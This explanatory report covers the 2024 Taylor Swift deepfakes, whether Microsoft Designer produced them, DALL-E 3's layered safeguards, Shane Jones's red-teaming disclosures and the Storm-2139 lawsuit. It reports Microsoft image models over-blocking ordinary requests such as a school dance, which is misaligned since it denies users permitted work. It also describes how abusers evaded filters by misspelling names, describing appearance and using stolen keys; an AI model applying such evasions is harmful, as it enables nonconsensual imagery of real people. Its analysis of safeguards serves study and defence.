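# Microsoft Designer, the Taylor Swift deepfakes and Shane Jones's warnings

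## Did Microsoft Designer make the Taylor Swift images?

On January 24, 2024, sexually explicit AI-generated images of Taylor Swift spread across X (formerly Twitter). NBC New York reported that they drew more than 27 million views and 260,000 likes in 19 hours before X suspended the account that had posted them. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* cited a higher count from The Verge of more than 45 million views for a single post in about 17 hours. Copies reached Facebook and other platforms, and X blocked searches for Swift's name for several days.

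Nonconsensual intimate imagery is sexual imagery of a real person, genuine or fabricated, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Microsoft became part of the Swift case on January 25, when the news site 404 Media reported that a group trading such images used a free Microsoft image generator. Within days, other outlets were writing that the generator, Microsoft Designer, had made the Swift images. If it had, Microsoft owed Swift and the public an explanation of how its safeguards had failed. If another tool had made them, people were still abusing Microsoft's product, but the most famous case of abuse had not involved it.

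### What "Designer" meant in January 2024

Microsoft Designer is a graphic design app. Microsoft announced it in October 2022 and dropped the waitlist for its free preview the following spring. A user types a description of a picture, called a prompt, and the app returns images for invitations, cards or social media posts. Designer made its images with DALL-E, a series of text-to-image models by OpenAI, Microsoft's close partner. Microsoft added the newest model, DALL-E 3, in November 2023, according to Neowin's *Microsoft makes another name change*. The app was still a preview when the Swift images spread.

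Microsoft also ran another generator on OpenAI's models, Bing Image Creator, and in January 2024 it gave the two products almost the same name. Microsoft's page *Image Creator from Designer* uses that title for the old Bing tool, and users can click through from a finished picture to the full Designer app. *How to create digital art with Designer (Bing Image Creator)* (2024), another Microsoft page, shortened the name to "Designer" in an update dated January 23, the day before the images went viral. The generator was built into Copilot, the chatbot that Microsoft had called Bing Chat until November 2023. "Designer" in a news story from that week may therefore refer to either the design app or the image generator inside Copilot, for which Copilot Designer is the clearer name. The difference matters little for Microsoft's responsibility, since the company ran both, but it would matter to anyone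 searching the company's records.

### From prompt to picture

OpenAI built the model, and OpenAI and Microsoft were each responsible for some of the checks around it. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes the company's own checks, the model's risks and the tests the company ran before release.

The earliest safeguard acts during training. DALL-E 3 learned from captioned images, and OpenAI tried to remove the most explicit sexual and violent ones. For this model, the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent imagery and relied more on narrow ones, such as those for graphic sexualization, because the broad filters had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women and biased the model against generating them. OpenAI found that an early version of the model could still generate sexual images despite the filtering.

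The next checks apply to the text of the request. In ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, a request goes first to a language model, which can refuse it. A prompt filter can also block the request because of its wording, using a classifier to look for messages that break OpenAI's rules and blocklists to catch particular terms. If the request passes these checks, ChatGPT rewrites it into a fuller prompt and removes the names of public figures, so that a named head of state becomes "a political leader". DALL-E 3 then draws the picture. It is a diffusion model, which means it starts from random visual noise and removes the noise in steps until a picture that fits the prompt remains.

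An output classifier then checks the finished image. OpenAI's classifier reduces the image to a numerical summary and computes a score from it. If the score indicates sexual content, the system can withhold the image or generate it again while steering away from whatever triggered the classifier. OpenAI had the most trouble with images in which only a small area is offensive. Its first classifier caught 1.6 percent of 64 hard test images, many of them of this kind. OpenAI then cleaned up the training labels, with help from a Microsoft image-moderation service, and added artificial examples with small offensive patches. The final classifier caught 78.1 percent and missed about 14 of the 64.

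OpenAI also tested the whole chain on public figures, using 500 prompts from early users that it already knew were likely to produce images of one. ChatGPT refused 33.8 percent of them, and the checks around the image generator refused another 29 percent. About 0.7 percent produced a public figure, and the rest produced pictures without one. These results are good, but they are for ChatGPT. More than half of the refusals came from the chatbot, and prompts typed into Designer did not go through it.

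OpenAI made the same distinction in a statement that GeekWire published on January 30, 2024. It said the underlying model had filtered training data and classifiers that steer it away from harmful images. It claimed that requests naming a public figure were refused only in "our products, ChatGPT and the DALL-E API", the API being the interface through which outside programmers use the model. The statement also said that OpenAI refuses messages that break its policies and filters every image before the user sees it, claims that most naturally read as being about its own products too. Microsoft was responsible for those safeguards in Designer.

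Microsoft described its own layer in more general terms. Its *Building the New Bing* says the company blocked certain Image Creator prompts and images and let users appeal when it had blocked too much. As a last safeguard, Microsoft could act against the user's account. Its rules forbid using its tools to make intimate content without consent, and it warns repeat offenders that it may block them, according to The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024).

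None of these layers is reliable alone. OpenAI's testers found ways to get prohibited images past the word-based checks on early versions of the system, and OpenAI gave this as its reason for using several layers.

### The trail back from X

A day before the images flooded X, Emanuel Maiberg and Samantha Cole of 404 Media had seen the exact same ones in a group on the messaging app Telegram that was devoted to abusive images of women. In a passage that Platformer quoted, they wrote that "at least one tool the group uses" was Microsoft's free generator. This does not show that a member of the group made these particular images. Even if one did, the group may have used other tools, so the images may not have been made with Microsoft's.

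The images were older than the Telegram posts. Ben Decker, founder of the threat-intelligence firm Memetica, said one of them was online by January 6, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *X has paused some Taylor Swift searches as deepfake explicit images* (2024). He said they were part of a campaign that began on fringe platforms in 2023 to produce explicit AI images of famous women. He added that people on anonymous message boards were discussing how to get around the moderation of image generators, particularly Designer's.

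Graphika, a firm that analyzes social networks, gave the fullest account on February 5. It traced the images to a community on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Bloomberg News' *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* described how users there had for weeks held daily competitions to get past the filters of popular image generators and make sexual pictures of well-known women. Graphika dated the first explicit AI image of Swift in the 4chan thread to January 6, which agrees with Decker. By the dates in The New York Times, the images reached Telegram on January 17 and X on January 18, almost a week before they went viral. The images therefore passed through the Telegram group that 404 Media had found but probably did not originate there. Participants in the thread praised one another's pictures and asked for the prompts. One complained that a prompt had returned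 a celebrity in a swimsuit instead of nude, so the safeguards worked at least some of the time.

The contest helps explain how people could beat checks that had done well in OpenAI's tests. If each attempt has a 0.7 percent chance of success, the rate at which pictures of public figures got past ChatGPT's safeguards, then a hundred independent attempts have about an even chance of producing at least one success. This is only an illustration, because the 0.7 percent rate covers any picture of a public figure, sexual or not, and Designer's rate is unknown. But a daily competition produces far more than a hundred attempts, and the players share whatever works.

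Graphika was less certain about which tool made the images than about where they originated. The thread encouraged people to get around the safeguards of generators including OpenAI's DALL-E, Microsoft Designer and Bing Image Creator, according to CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge*. All three products used OpenAI's models and two belonged to Microsoft, which makes a Microsoft product a strong candidate but does not single out Designer. Two years later, *Abusing Athletes*, López G.'s Graphika report on similar images of Olympic skaters and skiers, mentioned the daily challenges and the Swift images but still did not link them to a specific generator. By 2026 the 4chan users in that study were running unmoderated models on their own computers, where no company's filter applies. Such models already existed in January 2024, so they may also have produced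 some of the Swift images.

NBC New York linked a watermark on the pictures to a years-old website that publishes fake nude images of celebrities, but described the origin of the images as unclear. The Daily Mail found that a site of this sort had posted them on January 15. The first 4chan image is nine days older, so the site more likely republished the pictures than made them.

OpenAI and Microsoft were better placed than any outsider to know whether Designer made the images. OpenAI denied involvement. The New York Times reported the denial as covering OpenAI's "tools", while CBS News reported a narrower one covering ChatGPT and OpenAI's API. The narrower denial does not cover Designer, so it could be true even if DALL-E 3 generated every image inside a Microsoft product.

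Microsoft neither confirmed nor denied that its tool was the source. In the first days, a spokesperson told GeekWire that the company was investigating "out of extreme caution". Microsoft then said that it had been unable to reproduce the images, that its filters for explicit content had been running, and that it had "found no evidence that they were bypassed so far", as quoted in Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes*. This does not rule out Designer, because a filter can run normally and still pass a bad image, as OpenAI's classifier did with 14 of its 64 test pictures. Microsoft did not say whether it would count that as a bypass. On February 5 the company was still "continuing to investigate". By then it had also tightened Designer's filters, which was sensible given the abuse of the tool, whether or not these pictures came from it.

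On this evidence, a Microsoft generator probably made at least some of the images. The people who first posted them were competing to get past the safeguards of a short list of products that included Microsoft's, and Designer drew particular attention on the message boards. But this is an inference from the community's habits, because neither 404 Media nor Graphika connected a particular image to a particular tool. At least a couple dozen different images were circulating, so their makers may have used more than one tool.

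### How the claim hardened

Some later coverage was less cautious than 404 Media's first report. Platformer quoted the report's sentence about "at least one tool", then wrote a few lines later that the spread from Telegram to X had been possible only because Designer "created the images". 404 Media's own follow-up on January 29 was inconsistent. Its text was still careful, saying that the pictures came from 4chan and a Telegram channel where people were using Designer to make images of celebrities, but its headline was *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*. The same story also ran as *Microsoft Makes Swift Changes to AI Tool*, which makes no claim about the images' origin.

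Other outlets then cited 404 Media for more than its reporters had found. VentureBeat wrote that the site had traced the deepfakes back to Designer. Columbia Journalism Review wrote that, according to 404 Media, Designer had generated them. DT Next ran the headline *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes*, although the article included Microsoft's statement that it could not confirm the use of Designer. None of these outlets offered new evidence for the stronger wording.

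Some writers were more careful. GeekWire kept the phrase "at least one of the AI tools" when it reported on a letter to lawmakers from Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer who had warned in December of a flaw in DALL-E 3. SiliconANGLE (2024) pointed out that the people behind the images were still unidentified.

The stronger version has since appeared in reference works. OECD's *Microsoft CEO demands AI guardrails after viral Taylor Swift deepfakes* (2024), an entry with an AI-generated summary in the organization's monitor of AI incidents, describes Designer without qualification as the system people used to create the images. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 632* lists Designer only as an alleged source, next to an unspecified "image generation technology". Anyone who uses the OECD entry to count incidents by company will record as fact a claim that Microsoft had not confirmed and that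 404 Media had not at first made.

### What would have settled it

Microsoft may have had the best evidence in its own records. It says on its current support page for Designer that it collects users' prompts and data on how the app and its models respond, so that it can investigate harmful content. If it kept similar records in January 2024, its staff could have searched those from around January 6, when the first picture appeared, and compared stored images with the viral ones. Image Creator also kept a history for each user, which users could delete. A match would have settled the question, but finding none would have been less conclusive, because users could have deleted images and nobody outside the company knows how long it kept the data. In its statements to the press, Microsoft discussed its filters and its attempts to reproduce the images but did not mention searching its logs.

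Outsiders could have looked for provenance marks, which are data attached to a file to record where it came from. In the fall of 2023 Microsoft added an invisible watermark to Bing Image Creator's images that records the time and date of creation, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Bing Integrates Content Credentials For AI-Generated Images*. Microsoft has since said that Designer attaches these marks too, though it is uncertain whether it already did so in January 2024. A valid mark on an early copy from the 4chan thread would have pointed to Microsoft almost conclusively, but a missing one would have proved little, because these marks often disappear as people copy and repost a file. OpenAI could not easily have identified the images either, because in October 2023 it was still developing its own method for recognizing DALL-E 3 images.

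Microsoft reported trying to reproduce the pictures, but that test was the least likely to show whether Designer had made them. A diffusion model starts from fresh random noise each time, so even the original prompt would normally give a different picture. Failure to reproduce them without the original prompt means very little, and if Microsoft's engineers tried after tightening the filters, they were testing a different system from the one the 4chan users had used. A fair test needed the prompts that the contestants had been asking one another for, run against the safeguards in place in early January. Even a success would have shown only that Designer could make such pictures, which was hardly in doubt after 404 Media's reporting.

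## What Microsoft changed and what Satya Nadella said

Microsoft changed Designer within days, before anyone had established which tool made the Swift images. It first responded publicly on Friday, January 26, 2024, the day after the first report about the Telegram group. A spokesperson told 404 Media by email that the company was investigating and "taking appropriate action". The rest of the email cited Microsoft's existing Code of Conduct, which bans adult content and nonconsensual intimate imagery.

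GeekWire identified this as the code for the Azure OpenAI Service, which sells businesses and developers access to OpenAI's models for use in their own software. Designer was a free consumer app, and VentureBeat pointed instead to the Microsoft Services Agreement, which bars users from generating or sharing pornography. Images like those of Swift broke both sets of rules, so Microsoft's difficulty was enforcing them.

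Microsoft also told GeekWire, in its statement about acting "out of extreme caution", that it had already strengthened its safety systems. In another statement, which Thurrott quoted, the company said it had taken steps "to strengthen our text filtering prompts", which presumably means the filters on users' prompts. On Monday, January 29, 404 Media reported that Designer had new protections.

### What the new filters did

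Until then, users could get past Designer's safeguards by slightly misspelling a celebrity's name and by describing a suggestive picture without sexual words, according to 404 Media's findings as relayed by VentureBeat. Both tricks work against a prompt filter because it checks only the wording. By January 29, neither worked in Designer.

The best evidence for this came from the people abusing the tool. B&T's *X-Rated AI-Generated Taylor Swift Images Force Microsoft, X Into Changes* reported that 404 Media ran its own tests and read messages on 4chan and Telegram. One user complained that the tool was "toast" and that requests for Zendaya, Kylie Jenner and others were "all just showing generic girls now". Such users had no reason to flatter Microsoft, so the complaint is more convincing than a press statement. But it covers only the first few days and concerns only faces, so it doesn't show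 whether Designer would still make sexual pictures of women who resembled nobody in particular.

Users were getting pictures with generic faces instead of the error message that a blocked request returns, so Microsoft may have started removing celebrities' names from prompts before they reached DALL-E 3, as ChatGPT already did. That would be a sensible fix, because an abuser would learn less about what triggered the filter than from an outright refusal.

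Microsoft did not confirm this or give any other technical detail. It did not say whether the changes also covered Bing Image Creator, how many people had made such images or whether it had suspended any of them. It said of its investigation only that it had so far been unable to reproduce the images and had found no evidence of a bypass. Most importantly, it mentioned only text filtering and did not say whether it had improved the output classifier. A better prompt filter mainly stops wordings that the company has thought of, while a better output classifier catches a sexual image whatever words produced it.

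According to VentureBeat, some critics, including the former recording-industry executive Neil Turkewitz, thought the changes protected celebrities but might still allow deepfakes of less famous people. This risk is smaller for a generator that takes only text. A model can draw Swift from her name because its training data included many captioned pictures of her, but not of most private people. The criticism applies more to tools that accept an uploaded photo, as Microsoft's own image models later did.

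### The NBC interview

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, spoke to Lester Holt of NBC Nightly News on the Friday that the company sent its first statement. NBC broadcast the interview on Tuesday, January 30, and released a written excerpt beforehand, which GeekWire published.

Holt began by asking what the Swift images revealed about the technology and whether anyone could "get the toothpaste back in the tube". Nadella first spoke of "our responsibility" to place guardrails around the technology so that it produces safer content, and said there was "a lot to be done and a lot being done there". He then called for "convergence on certain norms" across society. He argued that if law, law enforcement and tech platforms came together, they could govern more than people give themselves credit for.

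Holt pressed Nadella on whether the images set off an alarm bell, and said that Microsoft had a high corporate responsibility that other players might not share. Nadella called the situation "alarming and terrible" and said "we have to act". He added that everyone benefits from a safe online world and that "it behooves us to move fast on this".

Neither Nadella nor his interviewer names Designer in the excerpt. GeekWire could not tell whether Nadella was talking about Microsoft's part in the Swift case, deepfakes in general, or both. The wording supports either reading. His remark about guardrails could refer to Microsoft's own image generators, but right after "we have to act" he spoke of "all of us in the tech platform", which extends "we" to the whole industry. Thurrott reported Nadella as saying that Microsoft must move fast to stop users of its own AI tools, which is firmer than anything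 in the transcript.

Nadella also didn't call for any particular law. VentureBeat described his support for working with lawmakers as lukewarm, at a time when the actors' union SAG-AFTRA was backing a bill to make sharing such deepfakes a federal crime. He responded quickly and was clear about the harm, but he was much less clear about Microsoft. The company was already answering 404 Media's questions about Designer that day, yet the excerpt didn't mention that reporters had connected one of its products to the abuse.

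### Why the filters are hard to finish

VentureBeat doubted that the January changes would hold, because motivated users would keep testing them. The doubt is reasonable because even a filter that rarely fails will probably let something through after enough attempts, which also helps explain the 4chan contest. Suppose, as an illustration, that a filter misses 1 percent of prohibited requests and that each attempt is independent. The chance that it stops 100 attempts in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one success is about 63 percent. After 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 95 percent.

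Users can get past even a much better filter by making more attempts. If the filter misses 0.1 percent of requests, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10 percent after 100 attempts and 63 percent after 1,000. One success is enough to do the damage, since other people can copy the picture without using the generator.

Real attempts are not independent. A user who repeats the same blocked wording will probably be refused again, which favors the company. But users also learn from refusals and share what works, so once somebody finds a successful prompt, the next person's chance is far higher than 1 percent. The company can respond by limiting attempts. If the filter misses 1 percent of attempts and accounts are suspended after ten tries, each account has only about a 10 percent chance of success. Suspensions can therefore be as effective as a better filter, provided that a suspended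 user cannot open another free account.

Microsoft treats the work as continuous. Its *Addressing AI and child sexual exploitation and abuse risks* describes each newly discovered bypass as a trigger for updating filter rules or patching the model. According to Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026), internal testers looked for ways to get harmful images from that model, the developers fixed what they found, and the testers tried again. The number of problems fell significantly over several rounds, and the remaining ones generally took moderate to high effort to reproduce. That is probably enough to stop a casual user, but the 4chan contestants were putting in that kind of effort every day as a game.

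Microsoft could make its filters stricter, but then they would refuse more legitimate requests. A filter that wrongly blocks 1 percent of a million harmless prompts turns down 10,000. X had accepted a similar trade-off when it blocked searches for Swift's name, which also stopped people looking for ordinary news about her. SiliconANGLE quoted an X executive calling the block a "temporary action". In March 2024 Microsoft blocked the phrases "pro choice" and "pro life" in Copilot Designer, although both have everyday political uses. Stuff (2024) tried the phrases and confirmed that they were blocked.

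Over-blocking was still a problem in 2026. In *MAI-Image 2.5 contact sheet*, an informal test by Nate's Image Model Arena, a newer Microsoft model refused to draw a 1950s school dance, a roller disco and advertisements showing people eating burgers. One tester's prompts cannot establish how often this happens, but they are the kind of request a design app is meant to handle. Over-blocking also mostly affects people with harmless requests, because someone who wants a party invitation may give up after one refusal, while someone competing to beat the filter will try again.

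### Policy proposals and a lawsuit

In addition to using filters, Microsoft later called for laws that would apply to the people making the images. On July 30, 2024, its president, Brad Smith (2024), highlighted three proposals for US law in *Protecting the public from abusive AI-generated content*. He wrote that Congress should create a "deepfake fraud statute" and require AI providers to label synthetic content with provenance data, and that federal and state laws on child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate imagery should cover AI-generated content.

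These proposals were far more specific than Nadella's appeal to norms. The fraud statute would have done little about the Swift images, because their makers weren't trying to cheat anyone out of money. The change to intimate-image laws was the relevant one, since it would let prosecutors pursue the people who made and spread such pictures. Only the labeling proposal would have put a new duty on companies like Microsoft.

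Smith's text introduced a 42-page Microsoft white paper, *Protecting the Public from Abusive AI-Generated Content*. The paper includes an early timeline of deepfakes that made headlines, such as fake nude images of Spanish schoolgirls and robocalls imitating President Biden. The timeline omits the Swift images. Microsoft marked it as "not exhaustive", so the omission proves little, though few deepfakes had made bigger headlines that year.

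In the same month, Microsoft later said, its security staff noticed someone using a customer's stolen access code to make sexualized images of celebrities. More stolen codes appeared on an anonymous message board. In December 2024 the company's Digital Crimes Unit sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Steven Masada announced the lawsuit the following month in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, after the court had unsealed the case and allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on.

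Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. In February 2025 it named four alleged developers of the group's tools, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). Microsoft alleges that the group collected access codes that customers had left exposed online, changed what the AI services would do, and resold access with instructions for making prohibited images. The services included Azure OpenAI and OpenAI's DALL-E image generator, according to the law firm Akin's summary of the complaint, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*.

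The users behaved much like the 4chan contestants. According to Microsoft, they entered thousands of malicious prompts, reworked the ones that failed and shared their methods. When a filter rejected a celebrity's name, some of them described the person's appearance instead, which is a weakness of any safeguard that depends on names. Microsoft said it had since dealt with these methods. It also said that provenance data attached to the files helped investigators trace the origin of many of the images. Similar data might have established where the Swift pictures came from.

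The lawsuit disrupted the group, whose members began blaming one another and sending Microsoft's lawyers anonymous tips. But it is a poor model for stopping a repeat of January 2024, because people could use Designer with their own free accounts. Microsoft's case relies heavily on stolen access and invokes, among other laws, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute against hacking. The final outcome is also unclear. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's list of the unit's cases up to June 2026, reports the seizure of the group's domains but no judgment against the defendants, although it gives the prison sentences in another case.

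### From DALL-E 3 to Microsoft's own models

Microsoft has replaced OpenAI's model in much of its image business. In November 2025 it added its own MAI-Image-1 to Bing Image Creator as an option beside OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-4o, according to Microsoft's *Introducing MAI Image 1, debuting in the top 10 on LMArena* (2025). A successor, MAI-Image-2, began to reach Copilot and Bing Image Creator in March 2026. By July 23, Bing Image Creator was "100% in-house by default", running on MAI-Image-2.5, according to Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Image-2.5-Pro and MAI-Voice-2-Flash* (2026).

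This makes it simpler to assign responsibility than it was in January 2024. Where Microsoft's own model is the default, Microsoft is responsible for everything from the training data to the final check.

Microsoft sets out its aims for these models in model cards, short documents that describe a model's uses, limits and testing. The *MAI-Image-2.5 Model Card* (June 2026) states an objective to "reduce" harmful or inappropriate images, including sexual ones, "even when requested by a user". It describes filters on both prompts and finished images, rules out using the model to impersonate real individuals, and lists depictions of public figures as a common area of risk. These commitments are modest, because Microsoft aims only to reduce sexual images rather than prevent them, and a rule against impersonation doesn't show that the software will block it.

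The cards also give no numbers comparable to the test results on public figures and sexual images that OpenAI published for DALL-E 3 in 2023. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026), published in September for the next version, reports safety results "broadly consistent with the prior model version". An outsider cannot tell from the cards whether the new models resist a determined user better than Designer did in January 2024.

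Designer has become less prominent. Microsoft removed Designer features from Teams, its workplace chat app, by the end of February 2026 and directed users to Copilot. Tobias Asböck wrote in *Microsoft Designer in Teams is being retired* that the personal version of Designer would continue "at least for now". Around that time, Windows Central's *Microsoft replaced Designer in Teams with Copilot* still described Designer as using DALL-E. Microsoft's July announcement does not mention Designer, so it is unclear whether the app has moved to the in-house models.

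### Editing photos of real people

MAI-Image-2 could only generate an image from text. MAI-Image-2.5, which followed in June 2026, can also edit a picture that the user uploads. To make a fake image of Swift with a text-only generator, a user must get the model to draw her face, and the company can interfere by blocking or removing her name. An uploaded photo already supplies the face, so the prompt need not contain a name. The victim can be a classmate or a colleague, and the software cannot determine whether she agreed. A filter must therefore check the uploaded photo, the requested change and the result together.

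Joseph Cox reported in *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (404 Media, September 28, 2026) that people were sending Copilot many requests for sexualized images. He had obtained internal documents from contractors who review users' prompts and uploaded pictures. At least several hundred people do this work. Users asked Copilot to shorten a real woman's skirt, enlarge a woman's breasts or put people into sexual positions. One reviewer described many of the prompts as "dubiously consensual" and said that the faces in the pictures are always visible.

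Copilot evidently carried out some of these requests, because the contractors judged whether the finished image did what the user asked. The report gives no rate, so sexual edits may be a small fraction of Copilot's output, and it does not identify the model that made them. Many of the edits it describes stop short of nudity, which may be why they got through. A filter built to catch explicit images can pass an edit that shortens a woman's skirt without her consent.

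Microsoft hired the contractors to rate quality, not to flag abuse. Their instructions were to trust their intuition about which of two edited images looked better. One contractor objected on an internal message board to having to decide which model had produced "the appropriate bust size". If Microsoft uses such ratings to train or choose its models, it will reward them for doing well at sexual edits that its safeguards should have stopped.

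## Shane Jones's report of a DALL-E 3 flaw and his letter to lawmakers

Almost eight weeks before the Swift images went viral, Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, told the company that he had found a way past some of DALL-E 3's safeguards. He had been testing the model on his own initiative, a practice the industry calls red teaming. Microsoft and OpenAI both say his technique did not work against their products. Outsiders can judge the companies' handling of his report more easily than the flaw itself, because Jones later released dates, letters and the text of one reply.

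### From Microsoft to OpenAI

Jones told his managers about the flaw on December 1, 2023. They told him to file it in Report It Now, Microsoft's internal system for security incidents, and he did. A reply came the same day, and Jones later gave its text to GeekWire. The responder wrote that the team watched Microsoft's corporate network and user accounts for cyber threats, and that his report didn't seem to affect either. They suggested that Jones try OpenAI's website and said they were closing the case.

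This answer was defensible for a team that looks for intruders, since getting an image generator to produce a violent picture doesn't require breaking into a system. But Microsoft's own generators ran on the same model, and nothing in the reply indicates that anyone had checked whether the technique worked in them or had passed the report to the people who ran them. Microsoft later said that one of its senior product leaders had shared Jones's feedback with OpenAI, but didn't say when.

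The responder was probably following Microsoft's usual way of sorting reports. The company ranks software flaws on a scale its staff call the bug bar, which it extended to AI systems in 2023. Andrew Paverd of Microsoft said on the company's threat-intelligence podcast in July 2024 that "at the moment, we're focused on security issues", a category that did not include harmful pictures.

Jones took the advice and submitted the details through OpenAI's website on December 9. He says he heard nothing back, and five days later he went public. That was a short wait, since security researchers commonly give a developer about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. But Jones announced the flaw without revealing the method, so his post gave abusers little help.

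### The LinkedIn letter

On the morning of December 14, Jones posted an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. He addressed it to three directors, Bret Taylor, Lawrence Summers and Adam D'Angelo, and to Microsoft, which had an observer on the board. He noted that the opinions were his own, not his employer's. He later attached the text to *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), his letter to Microsoft's own board.

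Jones urged OpenAI to suspend DALL-E 3 immediately, both in its own products and through its API. He wrote that the flaw let people create "disturbing, violent images" and that OpenAI still had not fixed it that morning. Most of the letter, though, was about the model itself. He feared for the mental health of children and of people affected by mass shootings, domestic violence and hate crimes. He wanted OpenAI to review the model's whole development, beginning with harmful material in the training data, and expected it would have to retrain the model. He considered it "not sufficient to add content filtering to a dangerous model" after training.

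This was a lot to ask based on one undisclosed flaw. Jones reasonably argued that bypassing a filter does harm only if the model can produce the forbidden images. But OpenAI's earlier filtering of the training data had not been enough alone, so retraining on cleaner data would probably have reduced the risk without eliminating it. His complaint that the filters were "not rigorously tested" was too strong for OpenAI's own products, since the company had published test results in October. Microsoft had published no comparable figures for its generators.

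Jones told his managers about the letter soon after posting it. He says his manager then told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded he delete it immediately and would email its justification very soon. He reluctantly deleted the letter. Over the following month he repeatedly asked for the explanation and offered to help fix the flaw, but he says the lawyers never answered. In January he attributed the order to the "legal department", and in March he named the department as Corporate, External and Legal Affairs (CELA).

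The order reached Jones through his manager, and he has not published a written version of it. Microsoft didn't dispute or explain it in the statement GeekWire printed. The company may have had ordinary reasons for the order, since a senior engineer had just told the public that a model in its products was a serious safety risk, but those reasons wouldn't explain the weeks of silence that followed. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board and could easily have passed the letter on to the directors, but by March no one had told Jones whether it had.

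### The letter to lawmakers

On January 30, 2024, the day NBC broadcast its interview with Satya Nadella, Jones wrote to four elected officials from Washington, Microsoft's home state: Senators Patty Murray and Maria Cantwell, Representative Adam Smith and Attorney General Bob Ferguson. He described the flaw, his reports and the deleted post, and accused Microsoft of "efforts to silence me". He said he had concluded that DALL-E 3 should be taken off the market until OpenAI dealt with its risks. He also cited the Swift images, which had gone viral six days earlier, and wrote that Microsoft "was aware of these vulnerabilities and the potential for abuse".

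His requests were more moderate than the ones he had made in December. He asked the officials to examine the risks of AI image generators and how the companies that build and sell them govern themselves. He also wanted the government to set up a system for reporting and tracking AI risks, and to reassure employees that they could raise concerns without retaliation. When GeekWire asked whether he considered himself a whistleblower and would seek legal protection as one if necessary, he said yes. In February he met with staff of the Senate Commerce Committee and gave them documents.

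### What the companies replied

Microsoft and OpenAI both responded through GeekWire. The table sets their replies beside Jones's claims.

| Jones's claim | The companies' reply | Evidence open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| His technique got past some of DALL-E 3's safeguards. | Microsoft: it "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its image generators. OpenAI: it "does not bypass our safety systems". | None that settles it, because Jones did not publish the technique. |
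| He used Microsoft's internal channels first. | Microsoft: it had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels" so that it could test his concerns before he went public. | The text of the closed case, which Jones released. |
| He reported the flaw to OpenAI and got no answer. | OpenAI: it "immediately investigated" the report on receiving it. | Jones's date of December 9. OpenAI gave none. |
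| Microsoft's lawyers had him delete his letter and never explained why. | No reply on this point in Microsoft's statement. | Jones's account. |

Microsoft's position is weakest on the internal reporting channels. Jones had used them almost two weeks before he posted anything, and the security team closed his case within a day. Microsoft later added to its statement that it had encouraged him to go to OpenAI because his report "concerned an OpenAI product", which matches his account. The company also said it was "connecting with this colleague" about any remaining concerns. Jones replied that nobody from Microsoft had contacted him about them as of five o'clock that afternoon.

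OpenAI's reply is compatible with Jones's account, since the company could have investigated promptly, found nothing and failed to write back. A short answer in December might have prevented the open letter, or at least forced Jones to explain why he disagreed.

### Did the technique work?

Neowin's *A Microsoft AI engineer claims he found security guardrail issues* noted that Jones "did not go into detail on the specific issues". Withholding the method was responsible while he believed it still worked, but it also means that no outsider can repeat his test. Neither company published details of its own test, including when it ran the test or on which version of its product, and Microsoft had strengthened Designer's filters since December.

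The two sides may also have meant different things. Jones claimed that he had got past "some of" the safeguards and made violent pictures. Violence is a matter of degree, so the companies may have looked at similar pictures and decided that they broke no rule. Each company also spoke only for its own systems. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that Jones later said the two companies put different safeguards on the same model, and that ChatGPT's already dealt with many of the problems he saw in Microsoft's generator. His account makes OpenAI's denial easier to believe than Microsoft's.

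Another user's experience that autumn gives further reason to doubt Microsoft's account. The Washington Post's *Microsoft says its AI is safe* (2023) describes how Josh McDuffie, a Canadian artist, found a prompt in October that made Microsoft's Image Creator produce pictures of extreme violence. McDuffie submitted it to the company's new bounty program for AI flaws, which offered up to $15,000. Microsoft rejected it because it did not meet the requirements for a "security vulnerability", then rejected it again when he described the problem differently. The newspaper's columnist submitted the same prompt and got the same rejection. He also reported it through a form for problematic images and had heard nothing a week later.

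Microsoft acted after the columnist called its chief communications officer. On November 27 the company admitted that "there is more we could have done". On December 5, four days after the security team closed Jones's case, it acknowledged that the prompt had used "very specific language to bypass our system" and said it had improved its safeguards. The exact prompt then stopped working, but a version with a few words changed still produced pictures of injured people, though they were somewhat less bloody. OpenAI's own version of DALL-E 3 blocked McDuffie's prompt.

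Nothing shows that Jones and McDuffie had found the same technique. But Microsoft admitted that one user had got violent pictures past its safeguards in the same weeks and with the same underlying model, so Jones's claim to have done something similar is quite plausible. According to *Shane Jones*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, OpenAI eventually met him to discuss his concerns and publicly thanked him for reporting a different, later bypass, which got DALL-E 3 to draw pictures that OpenAI's chatbot would normally have refused. His record as a tester makes a simple mistake less likely, but it doesn't prove that the December technique worked.

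### The link to the Swift images

Jones called the Swift case "an example of the type of abuse I was concerned about". He did not claim that the people who made the images had used his technique, and he wrote that an online group had "allegedly" created them. GeekWire made the connection sound closer by reporting that the flaw let users create "violent and explicit images", but in his letters Jones linked the flaw only to violent and disturbing pictures. The December letter does not mention sexual images, celebrities or deepfakes.

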